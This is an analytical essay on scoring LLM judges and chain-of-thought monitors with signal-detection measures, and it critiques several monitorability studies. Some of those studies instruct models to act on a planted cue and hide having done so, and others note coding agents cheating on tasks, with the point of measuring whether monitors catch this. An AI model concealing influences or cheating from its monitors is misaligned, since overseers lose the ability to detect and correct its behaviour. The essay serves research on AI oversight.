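When a judge or monitor gives only verdicts, evaluators can't calculate AUROC and usually combine its hit rate and false-alarm rate into a single score. Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and g-mean² are common choices. All four change when the detector's threshold moves, and accuracy and F1 also change with the base rate.

### One detector at three thresholds

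The table shows how a detector with a d' of 2 and equal spreads scores at three thresholds, with base rates of 50% and 1%.

| c | H | F | Accuracy (50% bad) | Accuracy (1% bad) | F1 (50% bad) | F1 (1% bad) | J | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74% | 50% | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 84% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 74% | 97% | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

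Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, or pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). When bad outputs are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, F. At a base rate of 1%, the strict threshold gives 97% accuracy while missing half of the bad outputs.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate:

F1 = 2pH / (p + pH + (1 − p)F)

F1 rises with hits and falls with misses and false alarms, but it doesn't count good outputs that are correctly passed. With equal numbers of bad and good outputs, a program that flags everything scores 0.67, slightly more than this detector scores at the strict threshold. F1 also depends on which verdict counts as positive. At the neutral threshold, with 1% of outputs bad, the detector's F1 is 0.10 if flagging is the positive verdict and 0.91 if passing is.

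Balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, which equals (J + 1)/2. Bad and good outputs have equal weight however common they are, so the base rate drops out. The basic form of g-mean² multiplies the same two rates, H × (1 − F), so a detector has to do fairly well on both kinds of output to score well. It is always at least as large as J:

g-mean² = J + F(1 − H)

When false alarms are very rare, J and g-mean² are both almost equal to the hit rate. But g-mean² can be above zero for a detector with no sensitivity, whereas J is always zero for such a detector. A program that flags half of all outputs at random has a g-mean² of 0.25, which is higher than the 0.20 for a monitor that catches 20% of bad outputs with no false alarms.

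Both J and g-mean² depend on the threshold. With d' fixed at 2, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers J from 0.68 to 0.48 and g-mean² from 0.71 to 0.49. Lowering c to −1 gives the same two scores as raising it to 1, but the detector then flags half of the good outputs, compared with 2% at c = 1.

### Choosing judges by balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators should use balanced accuracy to choose a judge. Their argument concerns judges that read each answer separately and whose verdicts developers use to compare how often several models break a policy or fail a task.

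An evaluator chooses the judge by testing it on a set of answers with known labels. Such sets are rarely balanced, because bad answers are expensive to collect and nobody knows the labels until the set has been assembled. Collot and colleagues conclude that the measure of a judge shouldn't depend on the proportion of bad answers in the set. This rules out accuracy, precision, F1 and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters and corrects for chance. For the detector in the table with a neutral threshold, kappa falls from 0.68 at a base rate of 50% to 0.08 at 1%.

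Collot and colleagues also want a measure that stays the same when the labels are swapped and that counts performance on bad and good answers equally, since both affect the measured share. The hit rate and false-alarm rate together would meet these conditions, but they want a single number because one judge may have the better hit rate and another the better false-alarm rate.

The difference between two models' flag rates is J times the true difference, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of that difference. In the earlier example, a true gap of 10 percentage points became 6. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J, and Collot and colleagues recommend it because its scale is familiar and standard software calculates it.

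The argument requires H and F to be the same for every model, an assumption that Collot and colleagues acknowledge. It failed badly in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen. But even when the assumption holds, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A judge that shrinks every difference by the same factor still puts the models in the right order, and an evaluator can undo the shrinkage by dividing by J, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does. With unlimited answers, any judge with a J above zero would rank the models correctly. J matters for ranking because samples are finite and a small difference can disappear in the noise. The noise depends on the judge too. If a judge flags a share y of a model's answers, the number of answers needed to detect a small difference between models is proportional to

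y(1 − y) / J²

When bad answers are rare, a judge with few false alarms has a small y, which can make up for a lower J. At a base rate of 1%, the detector in the table needs about 40% as many answers with the strict threshold as with the neutral one, even though its J is lower (0.48 versus 0.68).

This affects both real cases that Collot and colleagues use as evidence. Each case compares two judges on 1,000 labelled answers. The d' and c values below are calculated from their counts with the log-linear correction.

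| Case and judge | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, A | 76% | 15% | 0.81 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| Policy violations, B | 57% | 8% | 0.75 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| 20% positive, A | 25% | 2.5% | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 20% positive, B | 20% | 0% | 0.60 | 2.39 | 2.03 |

For policy violations, judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues say correctly identifies the better judge. Most of A's lead in balanced accuracy comes from its threshold. With neutral thresholds, J would be about 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B, and the set's 83 violations are too few to establish a difference that small. A is also not clearly better for comparing models. An evaluator would need about 3,900 answers from each model with A, or 3,800 with B, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation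 rates of 8% and 4%.

In the other case, balanced accuracy seems to pick the wrong judge. B is much more sensitive than A, but very reluctant to flag. B raised no false alarms on 800 good answers, so its exact d' depends on the correction used. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 0.37%, about the highest this result allows, its d' would be about 1.8, still well above A's. Even with its current reluctance to flag, B is also better for comparing models, because detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 10% would take about 1,100 answers per model with B and 1,700 with A.

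Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each time checking which judge best ranked five models.

| Measure used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 for each class) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy did best, and its advantage over accuracy grew when bad answers were rare in the labelled set. But the simulation drew H and F independently, each between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than chance. Balanced accuracy is good at rejecting those. The simulation is weaker evidence about choosing between two decent judges with different thresholds, which is the choice in both real cases.

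Balanced accuracy is enough when the judges' verdicts are fixed, bad answers are fairly common and the two kinds of error matter about equally. It is also enough if the evaluator tunes every judge's threshold before comparing the judges. Collot and colleagues recommend using separate labelled data to choose the threshold with the highest J. When the spreads are equal, this is the neutral threshold, where balanced accuracy is Φ(d'/2), so it ranks judges by sensitivity alone. For rare behaviour, the evaluator should then choose a stricter threshold for actual use.

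### g-mean² and answers that a cue may have caused

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced g-mean² as a score for monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can work out something about a model's behaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The basic H × (1 − F) is enough in tests where evaluators can label the behaviour directly, for example when a coding agent cheats on a task that has no honest solution.

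Other tests add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is C, and ask the monitor whether the cue influenced the model. A model that answers C after the hint might have answered C anyway, so the evaluator has no correct labels showing which C answers the monitor should flag.

Guan and colleagues deal with this by running the same questions without the cue. Let p₁ be the share of runs that give the cued answer when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. The cue must have caused at least this fraction of the cued answers:

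R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

The evaluator divides the monitor's flag rate on cued answers by R, the minimum share of those answers due to the hint, and caps the result at 1. Suppose the hint points to C, and a model answers C in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 with it. At least 30 of the 50 are due to the hint, so R is 0.6. If the monitor flags 24 of the 50, its adjusted hit rate is 0.48/0.6, or 0.8.

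For false alarms there are two groups of runs: those with the cue in which the model gave a different answer, and those without the cue. The score uses the geometric mean of the two rates of correct passes:

g-mean² = (adjusted hit rate) × √[(1 − F with cue) × (1 − F without cue)]

A monitor therefore can't get a high score just by doing well on runs without the cue, which are usually easy.

The adjusted hit rate is generous, because it assumes that every flag fell on an answer the cue had caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that it is an upper bound on the share of caused answers that the monitor catches. They also give a lower bound:

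(flag rate on cued answers + R − 1)/R, or zero if this is negative

In the example, as many as 20 of the 24 flags could have been on answers that the model would have given anyway. The monitor would then have caught only 4 of the 30 answers caused by the cue, or 13%. It may be catching anywhere from 13% to 80% of them, and more runs wouldn't narrow the range. The bounds meet only when the model never gives the cued answer without the cue. A research note by Guan and colleagues, also from October 2026, derives equivalent bounds.

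Whether a training method appears to help can depend on whether the score uses the upper or lower bound. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe the role of cues in their reasoning. On one set of logic problems, the training raised a small Qwen model's score by 12.45 points with the upper bound but lowered it by 6.22 points with the lower bound.

Papers also calculate g-mean² in different ways, so the same results can give very different scores. Suppose the monitor in the example flags 10% of the runs where the model saw the hint but didn't give the hinted answer, and 2% of the runs without a hint.

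| Version of g-mean² | Score |
|---|---|
| Hit rate without adjustment | 0.45 |
| Upper bound | 0.75 |
| Upper bound, false alarms from cued runs only | 0.72 |
| Lower bound, false alarms from cued runs only | 0.12 |

The adjustment also makes the score depend on how strongly the cue works. If R is 0.2, a monitor that flags 20% of all runs at random gets a perfect adjusted hit rate and a score of 0.80. The monitor's lower bound is zero, which describes its performance more accurately.

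For the same reason, a model can score lower because it has become easier to influence. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained models to reason more briefly. On medical questions with misleading cues, the most compressed version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.62, against 0.87 before training. Part of this drop may reflect the cues' stronger influence on the model rather than a change in what its reasoning reveals. One cue, a claim that most colleagues favour a certain answer, raised the share of cued answers by 21 percentage points before training and by 31 afterwards. If the model gave the cued answer 10% of the time without the cue, R would rise from 0.68 to 0.76, and the same flag rate would give a score about a tenth lower.

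Lewis-Lim and colleagues also examined the content of the reasoning, which is better evidence of a real loss. In the compressed model, 37% of the responses that gave the cued answer mentioned the cue only as confirmation of a clinical argument, up from 11%. Such responses give a monitor little basis for flagging them.

A very strong cue causes a different problem, because it leaves few runs in which the model saw the cue and ignored it. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, had only 15 such runs in one test, and the monitor flagged all of them. That would have made g-mean² zero, so they sensibly reported no score. Lewis-Lim and colleagues count the rate of correct passes as 1 when the model never ignores the cue. Under that rule, the score would have been about 0.93 if the model had followed the cue in those 15 runs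 as well.

### Whether the score belongs to the model or the monitor

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied how a model's monitorability changes during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They say monitorability refers to intrinsic properties of the model, independent of the monitor's capabilities. They measure it with g-mean², using Qwen2.5-32B as the main monitor.

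This description of the score can't be right, because all the score's hit and false-alarm terms come from the monitor's verdicts. Moving the monitor's threshold changes the score even when the model's reasoning stays the same. Xiong and colleagues themselves describe a higher score as better monitorability with respect to the monitor used, and Fu and colleagues define monitorability as depending on both the model and the monitor.

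The effect can be large. Duzan and Stickland gave the same reasoning to five monitors, built from three language models and three kinds of prompt. On one set of everyday choices, the monitors caught between 4% and 23% of the cases in which a casual remark had changed the model's decision. Remarks were harder for all five to detect than direct instructions, so the ordering of the two was more consistent across monitors than the detection rates were.

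A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. If the monitor and its prompt stay fixed, a change in the score must come from the model. But the model may have changed how it writes without revealing more. If training made a model mention hints more often, whether or not it followed them, the monitor would flag more runs of both kinds, just as it would with a lower threshold.

Xiong and colleagues report average gains of 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. They attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the prompt, and the latter could change either sensitivity or response bias. For comparison, the detector with a d' of 2 gains 0.22 when c falls from 1 to 0. Comparing the hit and false-alarm rates before and after training would help distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in bias.

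### Few hits and few false alarms

Duzan and Stickland make a more careful claim about what a low score means. They gave seven reasoning models a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a remark that an airline has been criticised for its labour practices. One version of the prompt mentioned the detail in passing, and the other told the model to act on it and hide having done so. They told a monitor based on GPT-5 which detail to look for and had it judge whether the detail had influenced the model.

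The table gives Duzan and Stickland's results for three of the four tasks. "Cue ignored" means the model received the detail but didn't change its answer. Duzan and Stickland use the unadjusted hit rate, and the d' values assume equal spreads.

| Task and version | H | F, cue ignored | F, no cue | g-mean² | d', cue ignored | d', no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, aside | 16.2% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.16 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
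| Everyday choices, instruction | 62.3% | 38.7% | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Ratings, aside | 57.4% | 28.1% | 0.2% | 0.49 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Ratings, instruction | 68.5% | 47.4% | 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Hard exam questions, aside | 18.7% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Hard exam questions, instruction | 60.3% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 0.52 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

(For the exam questions, the "aside" is a pattern in the worked examples, whose correct answers all have the same position.)

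Duzan and Stickland argue that the low scores for asides in everyday choices and exam questions reflect a truly low hit rate, not a poorly calibrated monitor. They write that the monitor rarely returns a yes because the reasoning rarely shows the influence.

A low hit rate with almost no false alarms doesn't establish that a monitor has poor sensitivity, because a strict threshold can produce the same pattern. Suppose a monitor has a hit rate (H) of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.003. Its g-mean² is only 0.30, but if the monitor's scores for good and bad outputs have equal spreads, its sensitivity (d') is about 2.2 and its response bias (c) is about 1.6. With a neutral threshold, it would catch 87% of the bad outputs and flag 13% of the good ones, which would raise its g-mean² to 0.75.

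The monitor's real results on asides in everyday choices fit two explanations about equally well. If the evidence in affected and unaffected runs follows bell curves with equal spread, the monitor is strict and not very sensitive. A neutral threshold would then catch 68% of the affected runs while flagging 32% of the unaffected ones, where the model ignored the cue. Alternatively, about 14% of the affected runs may contain an admission while the rest look just like unaffected runs. In that case, a threshold that flags 32% of the unaffected runs would catch only about 42% of the affected ones, and most of the additional hits would come by chance. A single operating point can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the monitor again at a looser threshold could.

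Duzan and Stickland have some evidence that admissions were missing. Even when a run counted as detected if any of their five monitors flagged it, which works somewhat like a looser threshold, the hit rate for asides was only 27% for everyday choices and 21% for exam questions. A person who didn't know the main monitor's verdicts also read 20 runs it had missed from these two tasks, and saw an influence in only one.

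This makes their explanation more likely than the scores alone do. But the monitors and the person all gave yes-or-no verdicts, and a grader that requires a fairly definite sign of influence will answer no when the reasoning is merely suspicious. Asking the monitors for a probability from 0 to 100 would show whether they rate the missed runs even slightly higher than unaffected ones.

Duzan and Stickland could reasonably reply that their main claim is comparative. If two detectors have the same false-alarm rate, the one that catches more bad outputs discriminates better at that rate, however the evidence is distributed. The monitor used the same prompt for both versions of the cue, and its false-alarm rate on runs without a cue was 0.6% for everyday choices. At that rate, it caught 62% of cases where the cue was an instruction and 16% where it was an aside, a gap that a difference in threshold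 can't explain.

The reply works only for comparisons with runs that had no cue. In those comparisons, the monitor can succeed by detecting that the model discussed an instruction, without determining whether the instruction changed the answer. When the model saw the cue and ignored it, the false-alarm rates were no longer equal: the monitor flagged 39% of runs with instructions and 3% of runs with asides. On this comparison, d' is higher for asides (0.9) than for instructions (0.6).

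Duzan and Stickland point out that a model that disobeys an instruction often still discusses it, which makes those runs unusually hard to tell from runs where the instruction changed the answer. The reversal therefore doesn't show that asides are easier to detect. Their results support the claim that monitors notice instructions more often than asides, but they are much weaker evidence that monitors are better at recognising when an instruction changed the answer.

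### Component rates in *Value Leakage*

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, report g-mean² together with the rates it is calculated from. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates tended to fall on the side that benefited the good cause. A GPT-5.4 monitor then read the reasoning, with all the numbers hidden, and judged whether the bet had influenced the estimate.

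Recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models had the highest scores, and recent Claude and Kimi models the lowest. Betley and colleagues plot five rates for each model: the monitor's flag rate on good-side estimates, the adjusted hit rate, the two rates of correct passes, and R. The rates of correct passes were at or near 1 for every model, so the differences in score came almost entirely from the adjusted hit rate.

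Showing R separately is useful because it varies widely between models here. The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so p₀ is one half. About 58% of GPT-5.6's estimates landed on the good side, which makes R about 0.14. About 90% of Claude Opus 4.8's did, which makes R about 0.44. These figures are averages, whereas the paper calculates the score question by question. For a perfect adjusted hit rate, a monitor needs to flag only 14% of GPT-5.6's good-side estimates, but 44% of Claude's. Some of GPT-5.6's score may therefore come from its being less biased.

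R also assumes that the bet affected only estimates that would otherwise have landed on the bad side. Betley and colleagues find this implausible and prefer to assume that the bet affected estimates regardless of where they would have landed. Their assumption doubles the number of influenced estimates and would halve the adjusted hit rate wherever the cap of 1 doesn't apply.

Even when false-alarm rates are this low, the differences between them matter, so a higher hit rate doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. With equal spreads, a monitor that catches 30% of influenced answers and flags 0.3% of the others has a d' of 2.2. One that catches 40% and flags 3% has a d' of 1.6. The second monitor still has the higher g-mean² (0.39 against 0.30), because the rates of correct passes, 0.997 and 0.97, are both near 1 and barely affect it.

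## Language models as judges: what moves the threshold

A language-model judge usually gives a verdict without a score, so nobody sets its threshold directly. The threshold depends on which model does the judging, how its instructions are worded and what it reads along with the output. Changing any of these can also change the judge's sensitivity, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

### Accounts of careful checking

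AI agents often explain how they reached their answer. A judge that reads "I verified every requirement" might assume the checking was done and let mistakes through, or it might become more suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five language models overseeing an assistant's restaurant recommendations.

In one of the 19 tasks, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville that was cheap and had good food and good service. The overseer saw four restaurants with their price tiers, seven excerpts from real reviews, and a recommendation. The assistant recommended either Le Sel, which met all three criteria, or Chateau West, which was too expensive. Every flawed recommendation failed exactly one criterion, and the excerpts always included the review that revealed the flaw.

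Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the reviews the same, but varied the assistant's account of its checking and whether each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. The account was missing, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every criterion, or a walkthrough with an added claim that the assistant had rechecked one criterion. For flawed recommendations, that was the criterion the restaurant failed. A template produced all the accounts, and they always supported the recommendation, so they gave no real information about whether it was right.

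Each overseer judged every version three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments. Rejecting a recommendation counts as flagging it. These are the pooled results without labels:

| Account of checking | Accuracy | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 0.75 | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough and recheck | 0.70 | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

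Longer accounts made the overseers reject more correct recommendations without making them gullible. Across the results with and without labels combined, each step up in detail raised the odds of a false alarm by 44% (95% interval 28% to 63%). Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because the longest account caused no more false alarms than the plain walkthrough.

The false-alarm rates of the individual models were very different:

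| Overseer | No labels: no account → fullest account | Labels: no account → fullest account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | no clear trend |

Chen and colleagues' description of the two Claude models as robust is a little strong for the condition without labels. In that condition, the interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect as large as the one estimated for MiniMax.

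Labels reduced the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds (odds ratio 0.34, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.67). But the three open-weight models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed.

The overseers also had to give reasons. Two language models sorted the reasons for all 934 false alarms, and two people who checked a sample of 103 mostly agreed with the models. In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the overseers complained that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. This complaint never appeared when labels were provided.

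The total number of false alarms fell by less than that, from 592 to 342, or 42%, apparently because some overseers found another reason to reject the same recommendation. Multiplying the percentages by the totals shows that rejections because no review positively confirmed a criterion rose from about 60 to about 170. Rejections that cited real negative evidence stayed at 160 to 170. Some of these may not really be mistakes, since a restaurant with good service can still have a customer who complained about it.

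An overseer's confidence sometimes helped identify its false alarms. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemma's average confidence was 75.6 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen, which produced nearly a third of all false alarms, the averages were 94.4 and 94.9. Sending Qwen's low-confidence verdicts to a person would therefore catch few of its false alarms.

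### Whether sensitivity changed

Chen and colleagues conclude that sensitivity (d') did not change and that accuracy fell entirely because the threshold shifted. The threshold clearly moved, since false alarms rose by 21 percentage points and hits did not fall. But their data can't establish that sensitivity stayed the same, because the overseers caught almost every error.

Each row of the pooled table covers about 285 flawed recommendations and 285 correct ones. The reported values of d' and c imply about four misses with no account, three with the summary and none with the two fuller accounts. The log-linear correction turns zero misses in 285 into a hit rate of 285.5/286, so z(H) can't exceed 2.92. With a false-alarm rate of 60%, z(F) is 0.25, and the largest possible d' is

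2.92 − 0.25 = 2.67

This is what the paper reports for both walkthroughs, apart from rounding. A d' of 2.67 here means only that the overseers missed nothing.

With the walkthrough, sensitivity (d') could have fallen by nearly one, stayed the same or risen a great deal. With no account, there were four misses in 285 judgments, which gives a 95% interval for d' of about 2.1 to 2.9. With the walkthrough there were no misses, which gives an interval from about 2.0 upwards. These intervals treat the judgments as independent, but the judgments come from only 19 tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger.

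The results for single models are even less informative. Without labels, Qwen's d', calculated from the reported figures as −2(c + z(F)), is about 2.2 with no account and 0.7 with the fullest one. This fall is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that d' "does not collapse", but it is no more reliable than the flat pooled figure. Qwen caught all 57 errors both times, so the correction fixed z(H) at 2.38 and d' had to fall as false alarms rose. Gemma's d' rose from 1.9 to 2.2 because its misses fell from three to none.

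Qwen's verdicts with the fullest account were close to useless, whichever quantity had changed. It rejected all 57 flawed recommendations but also 55 of the 57 correct ones. A program that rejected recommendations at random, at a rate of 55 in 57, would have caught all 57 errors about 13% of the time.

The written reasons are better evidence that the overseers could still see the errors. In 98% of hits, the overseer named the criterion that the restaurant had failed, and this share hardly changed with the account. Even if Qwen had produced every exception with the fullest account, it would have named the right criterion in more than 90% of its hits. So Chen and colleagues may well be right about the cause, although their d' values don't show it.

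The improvement from labels may also reflect greater sensitivity, although Chen and colleagues treat it as the removal of part of the criterion shift. A label gives the overseer information it didn't have before, and greater sensitivity would also produce fewer false alarms with no loss of hits. An overseer that can't tell which restaurant a review describes lacks evidence, which is a different problem from requiring too much proof.

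A better test would use subtler errors. If overseers caught about 80% of them, 285 judgments of each kind would be enough to measure d' to within about 0.2, though repeated tasks would make the estimate somewhat less precise. Combining the existing verdicts and confidence ratings into one graded scale might also help.

Using subtler errors would also address the study's main limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The disproving review was always on the screen, so the study can't show whether a confident account would help hide an error that takes some effort to find, which is the case people worry about most.

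Chen and colleagues also calculate when the extra suspicion would be worthwhile. If half the recommendations are flawed, the walkthrough is better than no account only if a miss is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. This ratio depends on the four misses, and the interval for the miss rate allows ratios from about 6 to 55. If only 1 recommendation in 100 were flawed, the ratio would be nearly 1,500.

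### When there is no difference to find

Judges often compare two answers instead of grading one, and many can declare a tie. When they can, preferring one of two equally good answers is a kind of false alarm. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, measured how often this happens. They call a judge's preference between two empty or identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

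In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, three open-weight judges each made 120 such comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in 80 of them (67%), while two sizes of Qwen2.5 never did. Llama's rate is not a reliable guide to other comparisons, because most of these repeated the same two prompts, one with empty answers and one with blank spaces.

The judges also compared 60 pairs of answers that covered the same points in different words. They judged each pair in both orders, which separates a preference for an answer from a preference for its position.

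| Judge | Picked a winner | Preferred the same answer in both orders | Preferred the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 3% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | 45% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26% | 0% | 8% |

(The "picked a winner" column is a share of comparisons, and the other two are shares of pairs.)

Llama and the smaller Qwen look equally bad in the "picked a winner" column, but almost all of Llama's preferences depended on position. The smaller Qwen often responded to the wording, which might be reasonable if style mattered. Llama was also poor at finding real differences, choosing the better answer 61% of the time when it covered one more required point than the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

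Usami and colleagues then gave the larger Qwen a stricter prompt, which told it to declare a tie if the answers differed only in wording or style. It stopped picking winners between equally good answers. But when one answer covered one more point, its success rate fell from 94% to 50%. All the lost successes became ties, and it never chose the worse answer. When the difference was five points, it still chose correctly every time.

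The first version concluded that prompting moves the criterion, "not the resolution". A simple model can test whether the numbers fit. Suppose the evidence for a difference follows a standard bell curve around 0 for equal answers and around m when one answer is better. The judge picks a winner when the evidence is more than k from 0 in either direction. Then

share of equal pairs with a winner = 2Φ(−k)

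share of unequal pairs with the right winner = Φ(m − k)

With the ordinary prompt, the rates of 26% and 94% give a k of 1.13 and an m of 2.69. If the strict prompt changed only k, a success rate of 50% implies that k rose to 2.69. The judge should then pick a winner in 0.7% of equal comparisons, or about one of the 120. It picked none, so a change in threshold alone fits the results well. But zero in 120 is also consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, and a rate of 3% would put m at about 2.2, so the strict prompt might also have made the judge somewhat less sensitive.

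In a later revision, Usami and colleagues withdraw the claim that the criterion changed without a loss of resolution. They also add a test on 102 fresh items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, pairing a better answer with a worse one from each item. One prompt asked two judges to pick the better answer, and a stricter one asked them to do so only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice. Under both prompts, the judges passed a test in which the paired answers were identical. Under the strict prompt, neither picked the better answer well enough to meet the study's standard. For Qwen2.5, a test of whether the prompt's effect depended on answer order was also significant, which a simple change in threshold wouldn't explain.

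Identical answers are a weak test of a strict prompt, because the ordinary prompt passes too. A strict prompt should help when answers differ in wording but are equally good. The revised study has 51 such pairs in natural language, but no human labels to confirm that they are equal, so it draws no conclusion from them. For real answers, it therefore measures the strict prompt's drawback but not its benefit.

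Irrelevant material can also make a judge readier to see a difference. In an exploratory test in the revision, judges compared two computer programs while a third, which couldn't win, was either shown or hidden. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.8 correctly declared equivalent programs tied 100% of the time when the third program was hidden and 86% when it was shown. Showing the third program also raised how often it picked the correct program over a faulty one, from 92% to 98%. The increase in both hits and false alarms suggests a lower threshold, although the extra program may also have supplied useful information. The results for gpt-oss didn't change.

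Ties can also come from the scoring scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 values, and two-thirds of pairs had equal scores. GPT-5 then directly compared the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one answer was better according to a reference judgement. It picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was 78.5% accurate.

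So GPT-5 could tell many of these answers apart, even though the coarse scores didn't show it. But a judge that almost never declares a tie might also pick winners between equally good answers, as Llama did. The accuracy figure doesn't measure that risk, because it covers only pairs with a preferred answer.

### Lenient judges and weak ones

Some judges accept most of what they evaluate, even when it is invalid. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models that checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high school students. The models correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the paper calls "agreeableness bias".

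Taking those limits as the actual rates, H is 0.25 and F is 0.04, which gives a c of about +1.2 and a d' of about 1.1. The judges were therefore lenient and also poor at telling invalid feedback from valid. With a lower, neutral threshold and equal spreads, they would catch many more errors but still be unreliable, since they would miss about 30% of the invalid feedback and reject about 30% of the valid feedback.

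Strong judges can also differ in leniency while their accuracy stays almost the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the verified correct answers provided. They varied the detail of the instructions and how much the judges reasoned before answering. Less reasoning made almost no difference.

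Leniency here is the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. This share fell from 81.3% with minimal instructions to 52.4% with the most detailed ones. Multiplying the share by the number of errors gives the counts in the table, which are out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The d' and c values assume that half the answers were wrong.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
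|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 3.8 | +0.32 |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 3.8 | +0.22 |
| Long, with rules and examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 3.5 | +0.02 |

The longest instructions prevented 81 wrong acceptances and caused 150 wrong rejections. If 30% to 70% of the answers were wrong, c falls by about 0.3 and d' by 0.3 to 0.4. The judges became stricter and possibly a little worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

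The longest instructions affected two of the models differently. gpt-oss 120b accepted 12 fewer wrong answers and rejected 16 more right ones. Its d' was 4.1 before and 4.2 after, so its threshold moved but its sensitivity hardly changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 50 more right answers and accepted three more wrong ones, and its d' fell from 4.3 to 3.1.

The fall in sensitivity may be partly an artefact of the labels. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model and settings agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct. Two-thirds of those combinations used shorter instructions. A judge that correctly flagged a fault because of its longer instructions could therefore have been outvoted, and its verdict counted as a false alarm. About 125 of the 150 extra false alarms came from answers labelled this way. On the 47 answers that the researchers labelled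 by hand, longer instructions raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to which model was more sensitive. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest accuracy of the ten models, at 94.1%, compared with 95.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Yet if half the answers were wrong, d' is about 3.9 for Gemini and 3.4 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Gemini still has the higher d' if the share is 30% or 70%. Of Gemini's 214 errors, 208 were wrong acceptances. Assuming equal spreads, a lower threshold for rejecting answers would make it the more accurate of the two. Gemini may have been lenient partly because the answers came from another Gemini model.

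Examples in the prompt can also change the balance of errors. *UDHRBench* (2026) has language models judge whether responses violate human rights. Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar had 14 to 20 misses per false alarm without examples and about five with them. These ratios depend on how many violations the test contains, so they can't be converted to c. The study found that examples moved the judges' thresholds without consistently improving their agreement with people.

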